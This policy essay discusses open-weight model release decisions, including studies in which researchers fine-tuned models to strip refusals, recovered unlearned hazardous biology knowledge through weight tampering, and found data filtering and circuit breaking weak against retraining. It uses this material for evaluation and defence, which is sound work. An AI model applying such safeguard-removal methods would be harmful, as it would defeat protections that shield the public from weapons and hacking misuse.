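Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable when people can correct a mistake, as when a manufacturer recalls cars with faulty brakes. But if the first clear evidence against an open model is a serious attack, the government can restrict the next model, while attackers will keep the one they have. Supporters of open weights admit this. The letter's signers write that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", and AI Frontiers accepts that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model whose dangers appear only after release.

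Delay isn't always right, because it forgoes benefits and may reveal nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model would produce 10 units of benefit a month, a dangerous one would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a six-month delay would certainly reveal which kind a model is. If the chance of danger is 5%, the delay loses 0.95 × 60 = 57 units of benefit on average and avoids 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units of harm, so publishing at once is slightly better. If the chance is 10%, the delay loses 54 units of benefit and avoids 100 of harm, so waiting is clearly better. But if the chance of danger is 10% and the delay has only an even chance of revealing it, the delay avoids just 50 units of harm, and publishing at once is again slightly better.

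If a model might help cause a pandemic, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it can justify delaying release. Supporters of open weights would object that almost any fear could then justify withholding a model, so they insist on confidence in the risk estimates. That demand is reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where early cases do limited harm and help defenders learn, but not for pandemics, because the first confirmed case of misuse could itself cause one.

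Their best reply is that closing weights is also hard to reverse. A company that builds its products around one closed provider may find it expensive to switch. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that restrictions could push investment and talent into other countries, and these might not return when the restrictions ended. Brookings worries about regulatory capture, where powerful companies shape the rules to keep out new competitors. Those companies would have the money and the motive to defend a restriction after the original reason for it was gone.

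Some evidence supports this reply. After GPT-2, OpenAI published no open-weight language model for more than five years. Commercial reasons probably mattered more than habit, but a company can easily cite safety to justify a choice that also makes money.

Government restrictions can also do lasting damage. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, so software makers built versions with deliberately weak encryption for foreign customers. The government largely lifted the limits in 2000, but in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use the weak encryption.

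The encryption case also weakens the comparison with published weights. Congress can repeal a law, a company can publish a model it once withheld, and engineers can remove old code, even if all this takes years, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a published model. The reply is therefore strongest against a broad, permanent ban and much weaker against a pause on a single model that ends after a specified test result. Congress could reduce the remaining danger by making any restriction expire after, for example, two years, so that its supporters would have to justify it again with newer evidence.

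## Whether tests and built-in protections can be trusted

Every rule that relies on evaluation has a developer test a model before release and compare the result with a reference point, such as rival models, a fixed threshold or the state of people's defences. With open weights, attackers may end up using a different model from the one tested, because they can retrain the published model, connect it to better tools and keep trying for as long as they like. A test before release is useful only if it shows, with reasonable confidence, the upper limit of what those later versions could do.

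A developer can look for that limit by attacking its own model first and measuring how dangerous it becomes. This method is fairly well developed, but it tends to underestimate the danger. The developer can also train the model so that dangerous abilities are hard to add later. These built-in protections have worked well in small models, but there is little evidence that they would hold in the largest ones.

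### Testing a model by altering it

Most safety tests consist of prompts. Testers look for a wording that gets a harmful answer and count how often they succeed. Finding none proves little, because there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Even when testers do find harmful answers, the model may be able to give worse ones.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tests that use prompts with tests that change the model itself. They tested eight methods of unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge, in this case hazardous biology, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning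 changes to the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
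| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The second model still had most of its knowledge of the subject, although testing it only with prompts would have suggested that it knew almost nothing. Fine-tuning was especially good at recovering this knowledge, and Che and colleagues never used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. The last method in the table held up best, but it cut the model's score on a test of conversation from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

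Tampering tests also give useful warnings about models that stay closed. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of 65 models. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own private prompt attacks, fine-tuning still did as well or better on 60 of the models. Che and colleagues compare using these tests to designing a building to carry several times its expected load.

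The study covered only variants of one fairly small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. A tampering test gives a much higher lower bound on what can be recovered than prompts do, but somebody with more data or a better method could still recover more.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a much larger test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch.

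The staff used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In one round, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges.

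They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below its "High" threshold. For biology, they also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their findings with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human level | gpt-oss-120b after the extra training |
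|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% for experts | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that few specialists have | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the strong expert |
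| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured, but OpenAI expected a professional to complete all five | 0% without hints |

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

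From these results, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not train gpt-oss-120b up to the "High" level. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. However, two of the existing models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, had come out during the assessment. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek and had generally found the retrained version stronger, so the evidence for the second conclusion might have been weaker before those two models came out.

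Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". These findings are far better evidence than a refusal score, because they describe the model that an attacker could make. The comparison was also stricter for gpt-oss than for its rivals, because OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss.

OpenAI still calls its hacking scores probable lower bounds, which is reasonable because the training data was fairly small and included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. OpenAI also did not try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. But the reviewers worked from a draft, some unpublished details and an hour of questions, so they could check the method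 better than the result.

The hacking result is the less reassuring half of the study. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early. Better software around the model could fix some of these problems without changing its weights. A score of zero on the simulated networks in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what the same weights could do in 2027.

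Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. It estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. If a model had a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would fail all 12 attempts 89% of the time but succeed at least once in 367 attempts about 97% of the time. That many attempts on a live network would probably alert its owner, but an attacker searching a private copy of some software could make them without being noticed.

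### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. Some researchers therefore try to stop the model from learning it at all by filtering documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their filter searched for terms connected with biological threats. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to keep harmless documents that had been flagged in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

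The filtered models learned much less about biological threats than the unfiltered one and did about as well on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They also resisted later training on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of the best alternatives applied after training.

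Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the harmful subject than before. Circuit breaking, an alternative that scrambles how a model processes a harmful subject internally, quickly stopped working. Businesses routinely fine-tune open models, so they could disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

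But 300 million tokens is not a large obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $136 if each rented for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that even the relatively harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That would stop many amateurs, but not a government laboratory or a well-funded criminal group.

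A simpler attack needs no training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when each prompt included the relevant summary. Someone with a search tool or a folder of papers could therefore supply much of the missing knowledge. Adding circuit breaking blocked this attack, but no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

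O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the documents can read them without the model's help. That is true for an expert, but a novice may not understand a technical paper, and a model that can explain it and answer follow-up questions might still help them significantly.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. One likely reason is that important findings appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them still learns most of the facts. A developer's statement that it filtered the data therefore means little unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how the model did after retraining.

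### Do these protections hold for larger models?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering training data can work better as models grow, though both tested only small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

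The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, but larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up. Rathi and Radford show that filtering weakens more slowly than unlearning as models grow, a more modest result than the 7,000-fold figure suggests.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) added a second step to data filtering. After removing medical documents from the training data, Glarou and Jaggi used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers they needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

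| Parameters | Removing documents | Removing tokens | Removing documents, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the attack about 20 times longer than filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. The trend is encouraging, but two million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or fifteen long books, and about one ten-thousandth of the text used to train the model.

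These figures don't necessarily contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it may have achieved partly by learning the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions correctly. The subjects, filters and model sizes also differed. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of attacks and scores, which would make such comparisons easier if developers adopted it.

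All of these experiments used models much smaller than current ones. Inkling has about 140 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Thinking Machines also worries that a capable model might work out what the filter removed by general reasoning. A model with seven billion parameters can't do much of that, so experiments on small models could fail to reveal the problem.

Developers also have a commercial reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered web text did best. The experiments tested filtering out low-quality text, not dangerous text, but a company that wants as much data as possible will be reluctant to discard 8% of its documents for safety.

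Specialised biological models depend on filtering even more. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers then improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, nobody could tell how much protection the filter had provided.

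### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Much dangerous biological knowledge consists of facts found in specific documents, such as the conditions under which an experiment works. Hacking depends more on general programming skill. Someone who can find flaws to fix them can usually also find flaws to exploit, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate these two abilities.

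The best recent evidence suggests that a developer can't easily prevent a model from learning to hack by filtering its training data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built mainly for coding, reasoning and using software tools. Reflection kept material on offensive hacking out of the training data, but Beam still did better on hacking challenges than other Western open-weight models. The company rated the risk as limited and published the weights.

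Reflection did not train an unfiltered Beam for comparison, so the filter may have lowered the score somewhat. But a model that is excellent at writing software will also be fairly good at attacking it, and developers should assume that filtering gives little protection against hacking until someone shows otherwise.

### Benchmark scores and real uplift

Even a perfect worst-case score would only measure how a model does on a test, while the danger depends on how much the model helps people in practice. A model can outscore experts on written questions and still fail to help a novice who has never worked in a laboratory. A model could also score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on that test.

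Amazon's assessment of its closed model Nova 2.0 Lite shows the opposite error. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) gave the model automated biology and chemistry tests. It scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, somewhat above human experts. Amazon also commissioned a trial with nearly 800 participants, which found that the model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold for weapons of mass destruction but meaningfully improved the technical side of planning a radiological attack.

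None of the automated tests covered radiological weapons, so they could not have revealed this. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which was reasonable for a model running on its own computers. If Amazon had planned to publish the weights, neither measure would have worked, and the same finding should have delayed publication.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, partly because they need many participants. Suppose 10% of people complete a harmless practice task with ordinary tools and 15% do so with a model. With 100 people in each group, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the trial can't show whether the model helps. With 400 in each group, the range runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points, which narrowly excludes zero and so suggests that the model helps.

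Developers therefore need both automated tests and trials. The tests are cheap enough to repeat on every new version and can show what to examine more closely. A trial is worth the cost when a model does well on the tests or when no good automated test exists.

### How much margin is enough?

A model can keep getting more capable after its weights are released. People write better software for running it, connect it to new tools, fine-tune it and give it more time to work. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology experiment came from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser. Nova 2.0 Lite solved 10% of the Cybench hacking challenges on its own and 15% with guidance.

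Some weaknesses that make a model seem safe are easy to repair. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss open model, describes an outside hacking test. The testers found the model of limited use to attackers and well below other common open-weight models. It also failed to format its answers reliably enough for automated attacks. The developers decided that the results did not justify blocking the release. The comparison with stronger open models supports that decision, but the formatting problem adds little support because a modest amount of fine-tuning could probably fix it.

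A developer can allow for later gains in a model's ability by adding a safety margin to its test score. In an invented example, a model scores 62 on a test of hacking ability, and the trigger for keeping the weights closed is 70. The test has an error of 4 points either way, and the developer expects attackers to gain another 6 points from better tools and further training. The developer should then plan for a score of 62 + 6 + 4 = 72, which is above the trigger, so the weights should stay closed even though the model tested below 70. With the same margin, any test score of 60 or more would reach the trigger.

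The low end of the same estimate is 62 + 6 − 4 = 64, so the test has not shown that the model will become dangerous either. Hosted access could continue, because the model's present score is at most 66 and the provider can retest it whenever better tools appear and withdraw it if necessary.

More testing might settle this. If the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, an error of 4 points implies a test of about 570 questions. With about 4,000 questions, the error would fall to 1.5 points. If the score stayed at 62, the total would then be 69.5 and the model would pass.

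Extra questions would not correct a bad estimate of the later gain, though. If the true gain were 8 points, the model would reach the trigger even without an allowance for error. Developers could improve the estimate by comparing older open-weight models' scores at release with the best scores anyone has since achieved with the same weights. They would also have to state what period the estimate covers, because published weights remain available indefinitely.

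The starting score must come from a model that testers have already tried to make dangerous. If the score of 62 came from a version with its refusals or unlearning still in place, a 6-point allowance could be far too small. In the study by Che and colleagues, tampering raised one model's score by 40 points.

### Which results should stop a release

The table applies this reasoning to the results a developer might get, whether the trigger is a fixed threshold or a comparison with other models.

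| Result | Publishing the weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model reaches the trigger even at the low end of the error range | Stop | Restrict unless the provider's own safeguards hold |
| A trial shows that the model clearly helps people with a task that could cause severe harm | Stop | Restrict until the provider has added safeguards |
| The altered model reaches the trigger only after adding the test error and the expected later gain | Wait and test further | Continue, with monitoring and regular re-tests |
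| The model does well on knowledge questions, but nobody has tested practical help | Wait and run practical tests or a trial | Continue, with monitoring |
| Retraining removes the built-in protections | Judge the model as if it had none | No change if outside filters work |
| The altered model stays below the trigger with both allowances added | Go ahead, as far as this danger is concerned | Continue |

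Failed protections don't have to block a release if the model is harmless without them, as OpenAI concluded about gpt-oss. If the developer's case for publishing depends on the protections, the developer should show that they survive a serious attack on the actual model, because success in a much smaller one is not enough.

If a test result is inconclusive, the weights should stay closed for now. Fixing the allowances in advance largely answers the main objection to this rule, which is that a cautious developer could wait forever because no test is perfectly conclusive. In the example above, a model that scored 55 would pass with a total of 65, even though its test would be no more precise. The developer should also decide beforehand how much further testing it will pay for. If the result is still unclear after that testing, the developer can keep the model hosted and reassess it when a better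 test is available.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe model will pass by luck. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test. If the developer runs up to ten independent tests and releases the model after the first pass, the model has about a 40% chance of being released. The developer should therefore combine the results of all ten tests and publish the failures along with the passes.

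## When easier use should count as a trigger

Suppose a model that can carry out ransomware attacks needs $500,000 worth of processors to run. A government or a large criminal group could afford that, but most criminals could not. If somebody then compresses the model to run on a $10,000 workstation, many more people could use it, but its scores on ability tests would stay the same or fall slightly. A stop condition based only on those scores would not be met.

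This kind of compression makes a model more accessible without making it more capable. Thinking Machines has not said how large an increase in accessibility would justify a pause.

### Released is not the same as usable

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the debate about open and closed models focuses too much on what developers release and too little on who can use it. The paper divides access into three dimensions.

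| Dimension | What it covers | How easier access can add to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resourcing | The cost of hardware, hosting, running the model and fine-tuning it | More people can afford to run or alter a model in private |
| Technical usability | Interfaces, ready-made software, speed, the skill required, and limits by licence, age or country | People who can't program can use the model |
| Utility | Languages, images and sound, the length of text a model can handle, how recent its knowledge is, and documentation | Attackers can work in more languages, or use methods such as voice cloning |

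An open-weight model can be less accessible than a closed one. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at full precision on its longest inputs took twelve Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $300,000, not counting the servers, while anyone with a browser could use OpenAI's closed GPT-4. Small open-weight models narrow that difference. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, could run on a phone and had benchmark results comparable to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

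A better interface can also spread harm even if the model doesn't change. Solaiman and colleagues cite apps that minors can use to make non-consensual sexual images.

The framework lists benefits and risks for each part of access, which helps a developer decide what to monitor. But it sets no level at which a change becomes serious enough to pause or reverse a release.

### From sixteen processors to a desktop computer

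Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, compared with Inkling's 975 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) scored the smaller model at 40 and the larger one at 41 on the version of Artificial Analysis' general index in use in July. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the company trained an early version of Inkling-Small partly by using Inkling as a teacher, then trained it on coding tasks for two more weeks.

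Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (64.7% against 63.8%), but much lower on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge (20.6% against 43.9%). The smaller model is therefore more likely to match Inkling at hacking than at anything that depends on remembered facts, such as biology. A search tool would reduce the difference, since the two models scored almost the same on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online.

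Compression lowers the cost further. Thinking Machines publishes one version of Inkling-Small with 16 bits per parameter and another that rounds most parameters to 4 bits. *Inkling-Small-MXFP4*, by the Hugging Face user olka-fi, describes another 4-bit version, which reduced the files from 532 to 163 gigabytes. Thinking Machines' own 4-bit version needs about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the company had already made most of the saving.

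The table gives approximate prices for the processors or complete desktop computers that each version needs. The $32,000 H200 price comes from Solaiman and colleagues, and the others are 2025 retail prices. Current prices will differ.

| Version | Memory or file size | Hardware that can run it | Approximate cost | Who could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 16 H200 processors | $512,000 | Large companies, governments |
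| Inkling, official 4-bit | 600 GB | 8 H200 processors | $256,000 | Medium-sized companies, well-funded laboratories |
| Inkling-Small, 16-bit | 600 GB | 8 H200 processors | $256,000 | The same |
| Inkling-Small, official 4-bit | 180 GB | 2 H200 processors | $64,000 | Small companies, university groups |
| Inkling-Small, olka-fi's 4-bit | 163 GB | 2 workstation graphics cards | $17,000 | Small businesses, serious hobbyists |
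| Inkling-Small, 2-bit | 88 GB | 1 Mac with 96 GB of memory | $4,000 | Many individuals |

The last row is optimistic. mlx-community's *Inkling-Small-mlx-4bit* lists the 2-bit version for a 96-gigabyte Mac but gives no measured speed, and the files would leave less than 8 gigabytes of memory for everything else. Cheaper hardware has made as much difference as smaller files. According to the forum thread *Inkling-Small-NVFP4 on a Dual DGX Spark Cluster*, hobbyists were running the official 4-bit version by the day after release on two Nvidia desktop computers, which had launched at about $4,000 each.

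Purchase prices also exaggerate the barrier for occasional users, who can rent processors instead. At $4 an hour per processor, ten hours on sixteen H200s costs $640, which many criminals could pay. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) lists Inkling-Small on eight workstation cards at $22 an hour, so two cards at the same rate per card would cost $55 for ten hours. The cheaper versions therefore matter most to people who want to run the model continuously, or on their own machine so that no rental company has a record of them.

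Compression can make a model worse, but the published measurements don't show how much worse at dangerous tasks. In *Inkling - How to Run Locally*, the software company Unsloth found that compressed copies of the large Inkling chose the same most likely next token as the original 94.4% of the time at 4 bits and 81% at 2 bits. A different token isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures can't be converted into success rates. Olka-fi's version solved 95.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, but that test is too easy to reveal much about hacking, and olka-fi gives no score for the uncompressed model.

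### How ready-made software replaces skill

Hugging Face lets a customer start Inkling-Small on rented machines with one command or a few clicks. It also gives instructions for connecting Inkling to Pi, a ready-made program that lets a model work on files and use tools. A demonstration accepts speech and images. With these, a person no longer has to build the software around the model, though they don't add to the model's knowledge.

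The hobbyists on the Nvidia forum found that Inkling-Small's requests to use tools initially failed on their machines. One user had an OpenAI coding model write a repair, and the repaired Inkling-Small scored 76 out of 100 on a test of tool use. A determined amateur may now need only a few hours to get past an obstacle that once required a specialist, so a developer shouldn't count on technical difficulty to protect the public for long.

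Commercial hosting is cheaper still. Vercel's *Inkling Small* lists prices from $1.20 per million output tokens. One person renting the Hugging Face set-up at its quoted speed of 140 tokens a second would pay about $44 per million. With eight requests running at once, olka-fi's version produced roughly 500 tokens a second on two cards, which would cut the cost to about $3. The extra cost per token of privacy is therefore large for a single user but much smaller for someone running many agents at once.

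### A limit on the cost of a dangerous task

A stop condition could combine money, hardware and success rates into one figure, the expected cost of completing a dangerous task in private. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, plus the cost of setting up the model.

Suppose the task is a simulated attack on a company network, and the stop applies when the average cost per success falls below a limit of $10,000. The full version of a model runs on eight cards at a total of $22 an hour. Each attempt takes ten hours and succeeds 1% of the time, so a success costs $220 / 0.01 = $22,000 on average. A compressed version runs on two cards at a total of $5.50 an hour. Its attempts also take ten hours but succeed only 0.8% of the time, so a success costs $55 / 0.008 = $6,875. The compressed version therefore triggers the stop even though it is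 less capable. The times, success rates and limit are invented.

The measure can also show whether a more expensive model is a greater concern. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Small cost almost six times as much to run as Inkling-Small. If the same increase applied to individual tests, each success would have cost about a third less on AutomationBench-AA, where the score was about nine times as high, but about a fifth more on FrontierCode 2.0, where the score was five times as high.

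A sensible limit is the cost of the same attack without the model, such as the price of hiring a human intruder. One piece of research to build on is BountyBench, which measures the effect of AI attackers and defenders in dollars. Thinking Machines Lab recommends it to applicants for its safety grants.

A developer would need to measure four things:

- **Success rate:** how often a helpful-only variant completes the task, in the full version and in the cheapest compressed versions that an outsider could make.
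- **Running cost:** what each attempt costs on rented machines and on hardware that a person could own.
- **Skill:** how many hours people with a stated level of training need to get a private copy working, measured by asking them to do so and then complete a harmless task.
- **Trend:** how quickly these costs have fallen for earlier models.

The developer should take the measurements before publishing each new model, smaller model or official compressed version. After that, repeating them every three months would be reasonable, with an extra test whenever somebody halves the memory a model needs or releases much better agent software. The developer can't recall published weights, but it should use later results in decisions about its next release and its own hosted services.

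Costs will probably keep falling, so a model that only just passes today could soon fail. If the cost of a success halves every year, a task that costs $40,000 at release will fall to the $10,000 limit in two years. To keep the cost above the limit for three years, a developer should require it to be at least $80,000 at release.

The pause would end once the cost per success was high enough again, with the same margin for future price falls. Better defences could raise that cost. If organisations fixed enough flaws to halve the compressed version's success rate, each success would cost $13,750 instead of $6,875.

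This kind of limit suits harms that grow with the number of attackers, such as fraud and ordinary ransomware. It works poorly for biological weapons, because one successful attacker could be enough, and a person who can pay for a laboratory can also pay for processors. High running costs are never a good reason to publish a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

### Isn't easier use the point of openness?

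*Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. Amodei heads Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to praise free models. If much of an open model's value comes from being cheap to use, a rule that treats cheap use as a danger could block the releases that help people with the least money.

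The objection is right about most models. Suppose a price cut increases the numbers of harmless users and attackers a hundredfold. If the benefit from each user and the harm from each attacker stay the same, the net benefit also grows a hundredfold, so a model that was worth publishing before the cut still is. Easier use changes that only if harm grows faster than benefit. This could happen if high costs had mainly been keeping attackers out, or if attacks exceed what defenders can handle, as when a hospital security team that can investigate five break-ins a week faces fifty.

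The limit should therefore apply to the cost of specific dangerous tasks, not to the cost of using a model in general. That limit would not have stopped anyone from compressing Inkling-Small if Thinking Machines was right to conclude that the model didn't help with weapons or hacking materially more than other open models did.

Support for more languages calls for a different response. Solaiman and colleagues point out that it helps both native speakers and attackers who work in those languages, sometimes in regions with little monitoring. A provider can extend its filters to the new languages before offering them, which is fairer than leaving their speakers without a useful model.

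### Which changes can a developer still act on?

The other objection is that a rule for developers would come too late, because outsiders make most of these changes after release. Developers can't stop olka-fi from rounding numbers in a file, or Nvidia from selling a cheaper computer, but they can predict compression well enough to allow for it. Olka-fi used an existing open-source tool with two small modifications, and a developer could make and test similar versions before publishing anything.

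The Inkling releases also relied on cooperation between the developer and outsiders. Unsloth thanks Thinking Machines for access on the day of release, and Hugging Face supported Inkling in several popular programs from the first day. OpenRouter's *Inkling Small* describes free hosted access, which is available only through agent software, and says Thinking Machines logs the prompts and answers. Thinking Machines could have delayed or limited any of these arrangements.

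| Change | What the developer can do before publishing the weights | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model with similar ability | Test it and decide on its release separately | Hold back the next one |
| Compression | Make and test the cheapest likely versions | Stop offering its own, with little effect if others exist |
| Cheaper hardware | Add a margin for falling prices | Update the forecast for later models |
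| Easy hosting | Restrict its own service and ask partners to wait | Change its own service, and ask other hosts to add filters |
| Agent software, speech and images | Test the model with them and decide what to support | Stop supporting its own versions |
| More languages | Test safeguards in each language | Improve the filters on its own service |

A developer has the most control over a smaller model, because nobody else has its weights until the developer publishes them. Thinking Machines used that control when it held Inkling-Small back for testing. The control is incomplete, since outsiders can use a published model to train smaller ones, as Hugging Face suggests doing with Inkling. Developers should consider compression before they release the full model, because anyone who downloads a 16-bit version can make a 4-bit one. If the 4-bit version would be too easy to misuse, the developer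 should withhold both.

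## What a pause gains when others release similar models

If a developer withholds a model and a competitor publishes an equally capable one a month later, the pause delays attackers by only a month. Critics of pausing conclude that a company that pauses alone achieves nothing and loses its users to the competitor. Supporters reply that defenders can use that month to prepare, and that the competitor may take longer than critics expect.

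Both can be right, because the value of a pause depends on how long the developer's lead lasts and how people use that time. Several teams measured that lead in 2026, but only for hacking.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the organisations that advised NTIA in 2024 put the open-closed gap, the time by which open models lag closed ones, at six to eighteen months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that the best recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

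AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found the closed models with similar results, and compared the release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight suit someone with ten or more years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

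AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. DeepSeek's gap on this test must therefore have been more than seven months, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models.

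AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. An attacker would make that effort, so the real gap could be a little shorter.

Other researchers got similar figures with different tests. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, found Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 about equal to the closed models of 6–7 months earlier.

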